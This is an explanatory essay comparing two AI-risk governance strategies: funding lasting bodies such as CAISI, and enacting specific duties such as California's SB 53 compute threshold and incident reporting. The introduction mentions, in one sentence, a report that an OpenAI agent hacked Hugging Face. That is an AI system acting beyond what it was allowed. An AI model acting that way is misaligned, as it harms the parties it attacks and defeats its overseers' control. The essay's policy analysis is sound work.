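# Building Institutions or Winning Specific Rules: Two Strategies for Reducing AI Risk

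## What is the difference between building an institution and winning a rule?

AI governance is the work of shaping laws, norms and organisations that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Part of the field focuses on the most dangerous things advanced systems might do. Most people in that part want governments to act, but they disagree about what to ask for. Some would focus on building a lasting public body that can study AI systems and respond as they change, while others would focus on winning a specific, written and enforceable legal duty, such as a requirement to test a model before selling it. They disagree partly about law and partly about which approach will still work after AI or the government has changed.

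The risks take three broad forms. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm, for instance by getting expert help with a biological weapon. In loss of control, a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In accidents at scale, a fault in a system that millions of people use does damage in many places at once. Developers could guard against these risks without being required to, and to some extent they do. The usual reason to doubt that this is enough, given by Dafoe (2020) in *AI Governance*, is that companies and countries that believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners. California's legislature gave a different reason in the findings that open California SB 53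 (2025), the state's law on the most advanced models. It noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that reporting across the industry was too inconsistent to protect the public.

### A body and a duty

In this debate, an institution is a lasting body with a mandate, staff, money and some authority to gather information and make or revise decisions. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, divides the design of such a body into its purpose, its geography (who belongs to it and where it has authority) and its capacity (its people and infrastructure). The leading American example is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Its staff test AI models for dangerous capabilities, with no limit on model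 size. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

A specific rule is a binding duty, and the text of a law, regulation or treaty states what it requires and when it applies. SB 53, for example, applies to any "frontier model", which it defines as a broadly capable model whose training compute exceeds 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. None of these duties apply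 to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however capable it is.

The 10^26 figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Compute is a measurable proxy for what the rule is meant to address. It is attractive for practical reasons, roughly the ones SB 53 lists for officials to weigh when they propose a new definition: whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer. "Frontier model" ordinarily means one of the most capable models of its time, and different laws turn that into different tests.

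Another specific rule that advocates often seek is mandatory evaluation, a legal duty to have a model tested for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before or after release. SB 53 falls just short of this. It requires large developers to summarise any risk assessments they carried out under their own plans, including how far they involved outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators.

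### From a fixed number to an advisory body

Many options fall between a number written into a statute and a group of experts with no powers. They differ in how much the legal text settles in advance and how much it leaves for an institution to decide later.

At one end, the legislature writes the number into the statute and keeps the power to change it, as in California's SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions and recommend updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them.

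A law moves a little closer to building an institution when it sets a number but lets an agency change it. This is delegated authority, the power to fill in or update rules without a new law. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must amend that figure when it no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. California came close to a similar arrangement with SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its starting thresholds were 10^26 FLOP and a training cost above $100 million. From 2027, a new Frontier Model Division would have set the compute figure, according to the California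 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 1047*.

Article 51 also contains a broad legal standard, which doesn't depend on a number. The compute figure only creates a presumption, and the underlying test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". The Commission judges this with suitable technical tools, and can also designate a model by its own decision, using criteria listed in an annex. A model trained on modest compute can therefore still fall under the Act's stricter duties if someone at the Commission notices it, evaluates it and makes the case.

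Advisory bodies with no powers are at the far end. The AI Act's scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, but the decision stays with the Commission. CAISI is close to this end too. It sees unreleased models because developers have agreed to show them.

Strength does not rise steadily along this ordering. An advisory body has plenty of flexibility but no power to enforce, and the most powerful institutions are toward the middle, where a statute gives a body both a duty to enforce and room to interpret. The Commission, for example, has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

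Bills also move along the spectrum on their way through a legislature, as SB 53 did. An earlier version let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Lawmakers replaced that power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis written days before the final votes, lists this among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

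### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice, between "rules" and "standards". *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) classes the 65 mph speed limit as a rule, because one fact, the car's speed, determines the legal result. "Drive safely" is a standard. A driver doing 60 in thick fog follows the rule but breaks the standard, while a driver doing 70 at noon on an empty, dry road probably does the reverse.

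The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow reduced the difference between rules and standards to timing. A rule's content is set before people act, while a court or agency decides afterwards what a standard required. *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), by Kaplow, uses the example of water pollution. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids releasing "hazardous" ones and leaves an adjudicator to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

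Timing matters because it moves costs around. As Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued, rules typically cost more to create, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, and a standard costs S to write and s each time, with R larger than S and s larger than r. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of uses, n, passes a break-even point:

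n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time it is applied, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 each time. The rule is cheaper after 20 uses. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often and in much the same form, such as driving. A small number of companies release major frontier AI models a few times a year, and the models keep changing, so this arithmetic favours standards for frontier AI. But Kaplow also considers compliance, because people are more likely to obey the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. That matters a lot when the harm is irreversible, since a judgment after the event comes too late.

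Kaplow treated the difference between rules and standards as a matter of degree. A standard with published criteria is already partly a rule. If everyone knows that adjudicators will rely on a certain government study, the standard works almost as it would if the legislature had copied the study into the law. Rules and standards are both commands, whereas an institution is a body, but a standard needs some body to give it content. An agency that publishes how it intends to judge is turning a standard into something like a rule. A duty can also have a rule-like trigger but looser content. SB 53's trigger is about as rule-like as a trigger can be, but its main duty is much looser. Large developers must explain how they define and assess dangerous capabilities, and according to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill set no particular standards for those disclosures.

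### Two shocks and three tests

A policy that looks sound when it passes can later meet a capability surprise, an unexpected change in what AI systems can do or in the resources they need to do it. For example, a new training method might produce dangerous abilities with a tenth of the compute. Lawmakers sometimes partly anticipate this, as in SB 53's findings, which acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further legislation.

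The other shock is political reversal, a change of government or majority that brings opponents of a policy to power. This can happen outside the place that made the policy. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and Congress could override all three by preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Some bodies have insulation against hostile leaders, such as fixed terms for their heads or funding that does not depend on the yearly budget.

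Researchers who study how long agencies and laws last often use the termination hazard, the chance that an existing agency or law ends within the next year. At a constant hazard of 2% a year, about 55% of agencies would still exist after 30 years (0.98^30), and at 5% about 21% would. Real hazards vary with age and politics, so a constant rate is a simplification.

Existence, though, is a low bar, and a policy can clear it while achieving nothing. Three separate tests are needed. Formal survival means that the law or body still exists on paper. Working survival means that officials still enforce the law, or that the body still has the staff, money and access to do its job. Fit is how well a rule, as written, still catches the conduct it was meant to catch. A policy can pass any one of these and fail another:

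| What happens | Formal survival | Working survival | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A testing body keeps its name and mandate but loses its staff or its access to models | Pass | Fail | Depends on the rules it applies |
| Officials enforce a compute threshold, but developers build dangerous models below it | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A broad safety standard stays in law, but nobody investigates breaches | Pass | Fail | Pass |
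| A new government abolishes an agency and moves its staff and powers to another | Fail | Pass | Unchanged |

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. By November 2026 CAISI clearly still existed, under the new name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but how far it still functioned was a question of degree. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), another printing of the same Associated Press story, described it as having no permanent leader and having stopped publishing its research. The point about publishing may be out of date, because NIST has since listed a draft guide from the centre on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

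Rules also depend on institutions to remain effective. By Stan's count, the EU unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when the Commission's new powers began, and a duty that those staff cannot check is weaker in practice than on paper. Whether a rule still fits the models it targets depends partly on who may rewrite it. A body with delegated authority can fix a threshold that no longer catches the right models, if its leaders want to. Stix cautions that institutions are also hard to change once a government has set them up, so a poorly chosen mandate can last as long as a poorly chosen threshold.

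### Why advocates have to choose

A government can do both, as SB 1047 would have. Advocates face the choice because their staff, money and political capital (lawmakers' goodwill and attention) are limited. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, cites an estimate that only 15 people work full-time on AI safety in California state legislation. Time is also short. California bills usually take effect the following January, Moses notes, and an urgency clause to speed one up requires a two-thirds vote.

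The bargaining over SB 53 illustrates the choice. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill. By the final committee hearing, it had lost its requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the Attorney General's power to adjust its scope, and the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The bill kept its compute threshold and its duties to publish and report. In effect, the sponsors had given up delegated authority and kept a specific rule, though it is unclear from the committee's list how much of this they chose and how much opponents forced on them.

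Whether that was a good trade depends on one's theory of change, an account of the steps by which an effort is supposed to produce its intended result. In the institution-first version, advocates win a budget and a mandate, the body hires people who understand the technology, and those people make better decisions when something unforeseen happens. In the rule-first version, advocates win a duty, companies comply because they face penalties for a breach, and the duty prevents some harms or brings them to light early. A budget cut stops the first sequence at the hiring stage, while the second does not cover a cheap and dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* treats views about the path of the technology, and about when government action is likely to work, as the main points that divide such theories. Someone who expects abrupt technical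 change under broadly friendly governments has reason to spend those 15 people's time differently from someone who expects steady progress and a hostile successor.

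## Why do some strategists put institutions first?

Some strategists put institutions first because so little is known about where AI is going. A legislator who writes a detailed rule today has to guess which capabilities will matter in five years. Funding a capable agency is safer, because the agency will be useful as long as someone competent eventually has to make a decision. Winter and Bullock (2026), who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, develop this argument at length in *Radical Optionality*. They advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to use the time to build the staff, information channels and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. "Optionality" here means having many workable courses of action when a decision is needed.

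### Four assumptions and a long lead time

Winter and Bullock's argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that developers will build "transformative AI" within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows much about what such systems will be able to do, or how best to limit the harms and capture the benefits.
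3. A technology that powerful, with military uses, will end up under some government oversight whatever anyone now prefers.
4. The capacity for competent oversight takes years to build, so a government that waits for transformative AI to arrive will have waited too long.

Winter and Bullock use the third assumption to answer libertarians who would leave AI to the market. Hardly anyone thinks private individuals should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and Winter and Bullock expect people to react similarly to a technology of comparable military importance. They use the second assumption to answer people who want strict rules now. They argue that governments have a poor record of predicting technology, and cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Regulation also tends to stick, so a government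 that guesses wrong early may find it slow and expensive to change course.

The fourth assumption makes this an argument for spending on institutions now rather than waiting. An agency has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and obtain powers that are both flexible and lawful. Winter and Bullock assert, without measuring it, that this takes years. Some evidence supports them. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique from the think tank Institute for Security + Technology. The example is also a problem for the institution-first side, because Congress had left the definition to an agency.

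The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on capacity. They justify this with an expected-value calculation. A measure is worthwhile if p × B > C, where p is the chance that it helps, B is the benefit if it does, and C is what governments spend on it. If B is a better outcome from the most important invention in history, then even a p of 5% justifies almost any realistic C.

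The same calculation would seem to justify real burdens on companies too, but Winter and Bullock resist that step because they put the benefits of AI on the same scale as the risks. Powerful systems might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so slowing them down could do as much harm as good. They see no comparable downside to spending taxpayers' money. Their argument is addressed to governments, which can raise more money, so it doesn't show how a small group of advocates should divide a fixed budget.

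### Rules chosen to feed an institution

Several of the measures Winter and Bullock propose are specific rules. They favour rules that give officials information or room to act while placing little burden on developers.

| Measure | Is it a binding rule? | What it gives an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to government | Yes | Test results and details of how companies protect their models |
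| Public transparency duties | Yes | Scrutiny by outside researchers as well as officials |
| Audits, as a later step | Yes | A check on whether safety plans are adequate and companies follow them |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Warnings that a company has not passed on |
| Government evaluations | Mostly no; the first US step is to fund CAISI and write it into law | Results, and practice at testing |
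| Agency-set definitions | A rule whose scope an agency can update | Power to change which models the law covers |
| Security standards | Voluntary, but a possible condition of government contracts | Models that foreign governments have not already stolen |
| Hiring reform | No | Staff in reserve for an emergency |
| No early preemption | A limit on federal law | State rules that remain available |

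The reporting duty shows how light a burden they want. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the most advanced systems regularly report information such as safety test results. Winter and Bullock estimate that this would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, though some conservatives objected to the law that the administration relied on. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

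Whistleblower protection fills a gap that reporting duties leave. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. Other state protections cover people who report violations of the law, but a company can release a dangerous model without breaking any law. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover warnings about substantial and specific dangers to public safety.

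Winter and Bullock want agencies to decide what counts as a frontier model, since an agency can revise a regulation faster than a legislature can pass a new law. They cite SB 1047's cost cutoff, which they think would have gone out of date within months. They admit that agencies answer less directly to voters than legislators do, and that the US Supreme Court has been narrowing how much power Congress can delegate. They propose keeping each delegation narrow and subject to oversight by elected officials.

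These strategists think hiring matters most. They argue that governments should employ more AI experts than current rules require, and might add a "reserve corps" of people from industry whom officials could call on in a crisis. The UK's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and they consider even that far too little. In the podcast discussion *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) considered the danger that European governments may regulate without the expertise to enforce their rules. That worry is fair because the EU's enforcement unit is small.

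The institution-first strategy comes closest to defending other people's rules in the debate over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023) that it probably would not have reversed the moratorium or filled the gap it left. They would like a single federal framework to eventually replace state laws such as SB 53, but only after Congress has decided what that framework is.

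### Testing that turns into permission

Libertarians object that a government that builds the power to regulate may use it too soon. Bullock (2026), in a shorter restatement of the essay, concedes that nobody can promise that agencies given a hammer won't start "hallucinating nails". The reply is that most of the proposed measures only collect information or recruit people, so they offer little to abuse, and that elected politicians can restrain an overeager agency through Congress and the White House in the United States and through the European Parliament in the EU.

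Events in 2026 make the first part of the reply seem too optimistic. A June executive order put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), though Khan describes the process as voluntary. The policy writer Dean Ball warned at the time that classified testing could turn into a de facto licensing system, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Ball later complained, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, that there was no timeline for a standard that would make the administration comfortable with general release of frontier models. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a Senate bill that requires approval before any release as a formal version of what the administration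 was already doing. So a government can turn testing into something close to a veto without a new statute, because companies have strong reasons not to defy it.

People who fear dangerous models may welcome the delay, but it is a problem for Winter and Bullock, who count evaluations among the measures that do negligible harm to innovation. Developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, as Ball points out, so each week of waiting is expensive.

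A darker version of the objection is that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its enemies. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave out the common proposal to expand emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they believe the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a domestic company for its position in a contract negotiation. They also suggest that the law should allow officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Finally, they argue that some forms of capacity offer large benefits with little risk of abuse. For example, an agency that is very good at testing models for safety gains little extra power to oppress anyone.

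That last point seems right to me for testing skill, but the reliance on elected oversight is weaker. White House oversight can't protect an agency when the White House itself causes the problem. PBS News reported that CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House has already raised concerns about the centre's independence. A reader commenting on Bullock's article in AI Frontiers, an online publication on AI policy, made a related point, saying that a Supreme Court decision in June lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. An agency that politicians can purge will struggle to keep the experts the strategy depends on.

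### People before plans

An older argument for the same strategy comes from research funding. Dafoe distinguishes two views of how research on AI governance does good. In the "product model", its value lies in written answers to specific questions. Funding a vaccine project fits this model well. In the "field-building model", most of the value comes from developing people with relevant expertise, connections between them, and enough credibility that decision-makers will listen. Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from these assets.

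These strategists reason backwards from an important choice that a head of state, a general or a chief executive will someday make. In their view, earlier work helps only if it improves that choice. Since nobody can foresee the circumstances, Dafoe predicts that any blueprint written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, though the people who tried to write it will be better prepared.

The attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control shows why it helps to have adaptable experts whom people in power trust. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others foresee an arms race. But when governments negotiated in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on bargaining between the United States and the Soviet Union, technical details and individuals. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of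 people such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch, in Dafoe's judgement, distorted it and argued for it poorly.

Dafoe does not extend the argument from research to legislation. If a specific rule is like a product and an agency is like a field, the argument favours the agency. But the 80% figure is a personal estimate about research, and nobody has produced an equivalent for lobbying. Dafoe also notes that aiming at good products may still be the best way to build a field, because people learn by trying to answer real questions. If that holds for advocacy, campaigning for a particular bill may be a good way to train the people who later staff an agency.

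Dafoe's conclusion also depends on where the risk comes from. Someone who expects a single system to start improving itself rapidly soon should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. Broad expertise is more useful if the danger could come from many sources, such as military instability, surveillance or economic upheaval.

Stix adds a reason to start early. Drawing on historical institutionalism, which studies how early arrangements shape later ones, Stix argues that the first AI bodies will constrain or catalyse whatever governments try next. When something unexpected happens, officials often use existing bodies and legal texts because that is quicker than inventing new ones. Choosing not to create a body also has lasting effects. These effects strengthen the case for building institutions soon, but they also make badly built ones more harmful.

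*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of international organisations to show how centralised institutions can go wrong. They are slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. They can also be brittle, because a single powerful body gives lobbyists a single target, and the public failure of a flagship institution may discredit better proposals. An ineffective body that survives can be even worse, because it takes the place of a better one.

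Cihon and colleagues do not conclude that centralised bodies are a mistake. Having many small bodies favours powerful actors, who can afford to send representatives to every meeting when others can't. They think brittleness depends mostly on design, and they suggest periodic renegotiation, expansion in modules, and sunset clauses, which end a body's mandate on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A sunset clause is risky where opponents may soon hold power, because they can end the body by doing nothing. Slowness is less of a problem for a national agency, which does not need the agreement of 125 countries, but I see no reason why it would avoid the brittleness.

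### Does the strategy suit industry?

An AI company might be expected to favour light duties for companies and generous public spending on experts, and in June 2026 OpenAI proposed both. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called on Congress to make CAISI a permanent institution with clear statutory powers, adequate funding and faster hiring. Once CAISI had enough capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same risks.

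Khan mainly criticizes the deadline. A mandatory evaluation with no power to block is close to advisory, and the deadline weakens it further, especially when the evaluator is overloaded. Khan would replace the automatic permission with something like a time-limited extension. Liability for severe harm would remain, but a court judgment cannot undo a biological attack. Khan also worries about sequence, because Congress can preempt state laws in a day, but the evaluation methods meant to replace them do not yet exist. Winter and Bullock's position that preemption should follow a federal decision only partly protects against this, because Congress could enact a complete framework years before CAISI could run it.

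So the objection has some force, because OpenAI's version of a strong institution could not stop OpenAI. In July, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), used *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* both to praise CAISI as a source of lasting federal capacity and to warn states against "mission creep" into technical reviews.

The rest of the record is harder to explain by self-interest alone. The June blueprint also asked for annual independent audits, incident reporting and no blanket protection from liability. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI's political tactics, thought it far better than expected, but worried that weak penalties, selective enforcement and further compromise in Congress could make it ineffective. By September OpenAI wanted more. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists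 among the company's requests mandatory monitoring for misaligned behaviour and alignment evaluations that models must pass before deployment. OpenAI then backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, its first support for a federal requirement that outside auditors assess developers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic had gone further in June, when, as Khan reports, it proposed a system modelled on aviation safety in which the government could block or reverse a deployment.

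Companies have asked for both institutions and rules, so their support does not count much against either. Stanciuc makes the more useful point that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. It matters who can stop a release, what happens when the evaluator is late, and who pays. An established developer can absorb the cost of audits and evaluations, but Khan notes that this cost could be a barrier for a start-up trying to reach the frontier.

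Even if every company is sincere, a regulator could come to serve the companies it oversees, a problem known as capture. CAISI would need staff who have worked at frontier developers, because few other people have the skills, and many of them would expect to return to those companies. OpenAI also wants CAISI to work with developers on how to measure recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI development. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark for this defines what counts as dangerous, and that this influence would outlast the statute.

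Khan proposes fairly ordinary remedies: cooling-off periods, published methods, independent validation, and a public body that keeps the final say over the text. With only about five frontier developers, officials could also do the testing themselves instead of certifying auditors whom the developers pay. Specific rules are vulnerable to industry pressure too, as the cuts to SB 53 showed. But companies can bargain over a statute while it is in the legislature, while an agency that keeps updating its standards is open to influence for as long as it exists.

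### Light burdens until danger is clear

A reader who doubts that transformative AI will arrive within ten years could still accept much of this argument and want a competent agency. Winter and Bullock differ from people who want binding rules now because they think burdens on developers should stay light until danger is clear. Their position assumes that danger will become clear while there is still time, that officials will recognise it, and that they will then act.

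One reader of Bullock's article welcomed the separation between building the capacity to act and deciding when to use it, but thought deciding when to use it was the harder problem. Another objected that whistleblowing, reporting and lawsuits all come after a system has done something. That objection is too sweeping, because an evaluation before release can find a dangerous ability before the public gets access to it. It applies more strongly to harms that begin inside a company.

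Winter and Bullock's list of flexible rules includes a partial answer. Legislators can write "if-then" commitments, which are duties that take effect only when a stated condition occurs. These would stop an agency from leaving its powers unused indefinitely. But someone has to write the condition in advance, which requires the kind of prediction the strategy was supposed to avoid. The essay says only that a substantive response could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks to public safety are appearing, and it offers no test for when that point has come.

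Hashim and colleagues describe three federal bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, without preempting stronger state laws. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which fits Winter and Bullock's claim about the lead time institutions need, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

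## Why do others put specific binding rules first?

People who put binding rules first think the field already knows enough to write them. In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy (2025), a small advocacy group in Washington, published a federal bill covering the most powerful AI systems. That spring its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote a series of essays on why the group drafted laws and lobbied for them while most of its peers wrote research papers. The argument is that a company that releases a model too early keeps most of the profit, while strangers bear most of the damage if the model turns out to be dangerous. Changing those incentives takes a law, because research can only describe the problem.

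### Researchers and advocates

Using public staff pages, Green-Lowe counted about 202 full-time researchers on US AI governance and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. In Green-Lowe's view, governance research does good mainly by making advocates more effective, so a field with few advocates gains more from another advocate than from another researcher.

If ten researchers became advocates, there would be 18% more advocates and 5% fewer researchers. The switch would help unless losing 5% of the research made each advocate more than 15% less effective. This assumes that the new advocates would be as good as the old ones, which is doubtful, since Green-Lowe admits that people who choose research rarely have an advocate's temperament. It also assumes that research helps only through lobbying, but some of it reaches companies and government testers directly.

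Green-Lowe also thinks the best available policies are good enough to enact. Most would require a developer to consult someone else before releasing a billion-dollar model. That could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or an in-house researcher with legal protection against dismissal. Some details will be wrong, and compute thresholds will go out of date. But an imperfect law protects people until it becomes outdated, and waiting makes sense only if such laws will be easier to write later. Green-Lowe expects them to be harder to write, because the technology keeps changing faster.

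The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, makes a similar case in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), while admitting to a personal stake in the conclusion. One example is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences. Experts have recommended screening for years and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions it, but no US law requires it, and more papers on it would not obviously help.

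### Text ready for a crisis

Green-Lowe was not especially optimistic that Congress would pass the group's bill soon. The group planned to finish the text, explain it to congressional staff, and have it ready when some event made Congress want to act.

The history of steamboat regulation suggests that legislators act quickly after a disaster, and that advocates with a finished text may have a better chance of influencing what they pass. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati in April 1838, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a safety law within eleven weeks. It required "suitable" lifeboats and safe boilers without defining either, and left the judgement to inspectors chosen by local judges. In 1852 at least 70 people died in the wreck of the *Henry Clay*, which carried about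 500 passengers and two lifeboats. Lindsey infers that an inspector had licensed it. Thirty-three days after the wreck, Congress passed a far more detailed act, which specified boiler materials, pressure tests and the number of lifeboats.

Drafting also forces choices that a research paper can avoid. When Green-Lowe's group asked which department should run its proposed regulator, NIST staff said their agency, which does not regulate, had no interest in enforcing AI safety rules. The group concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. This complicates any plan to turn CAISI, which is part of NIST, into an enforcer.

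A crisis may not be enough, though. CeSIA's head found that Anthropic's Mythos model made ministers' advisers more worried about cyberattacks, but that their worry went no further, and some asked whether it was hype. The Center for AI Policy's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. But its funding ran out, partly because of its own hiring mistakes, and it closed in 2025 before it could test its plan. Keeping a bill ready for a crisis requires an organisation that lasts until the crisis, which is the institution-builders' argument on a smaller scale.

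### What a written line does

A fixed rule lets companies plan. A developer that knows 10^26 FLOP triggers certain duties can budget for them before buying chips. But under the informal federal testing of 2026, developers could not find out what would satisfy the administration.

Some breaches of a written rule are also easy to detect, because anyone can check whether a company has published its safety plan. Checking whether it took reasonable care requires experts, access and often a lawsuit. The bills that advocates have fought for mix the two kinds of duty. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) describes New York's RAISE Act as it stood while awaiting the governor's signature. That version required large developers to publish a safety protocol and to adopt "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks. Salib, a law professor sceptical of most AI regulation,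 argues that the loose wording is justified because nobody yet knows the best precautions. That is a reasonable defence, but the wording makes breaches harder to detect in the half of the law that matters most.

Rules can also equalise costs. A company that spends an extra month testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but if the law makes both of them test, neither loses ground. This works only if breaking the rule costs more than it gains. Leaving reputation aside, a company has reason to comply when

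q × P > g

where q is the chance of getting caught, P is the penalty and g is the gain from the breach. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the point at which SB 53's heavier duties begin, earns about $9.6 million a week. If a rule delayed a release and cost the developer one week's revenue, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would not deter a breach even if detection were certain. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the penalty would need to be about $29 million, close to the top of the $10 million to $30 million range that Salib reports for RAISE. SB 53 can manage with small penalties because publishing and reporting cost companies little.

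A specific demand also makes it easier to tell whether lawmakers have acted. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems. A politician can truthfully claim to have passed AI legislation without having addressed catastrophic risk, but a legislator asked to vote for an audit before release has to say yes or no.

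Finally, a duty in a statute does not disappear when an unfriendly person takes over an agency, because opponents have to win a vote to repeal it. Officials can still decline to enforce it, though. CeSIA's head thinks the EU could fail to impose meaningful penalties under the AI Act even for plain breaches, as has largely happened with its law on social media. Letting the public sue would make enforcement less dependent on officials. But Salib notes that two rule-first bills, SB 1047 and RAISE, ruled out private suits as a concession to industry, so their enforcement depended on the state attorney general.

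### Mistakes that last

People who warn against early rules usually cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle and set speed limits of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Members of Parliament argued about whether the flag-bearer should walk sixty or a hundred yards ahead. They had steam engines of up to fourteen tons in mind, but the rule later covered one-ton motor cars, and Parliament did not drop it until 1896. Many people have blamed the Act for Britain losing its early lead in cars, though Lindsey does not try to prove this.

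Dean Ball has a modern version of this worry. According to the CeSIA essay, he takes very powerful AI fairly seriously but thinks a bias toward action locks in bad policy. CeSIA's head replies that the real disagreement is over how likely disaster is. If the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a clumsy law. The reply is sound for someone who accepts those odds, but a bad rule can also raise the risk, for example by convincing legislators that they have dealt with it. It seems more useful to ask how much harm a given rule would do if it were wrong. A duty to publish a plan does little harm if it turns out to be pointless, while a speed limit can hold back an industry for thirty years.

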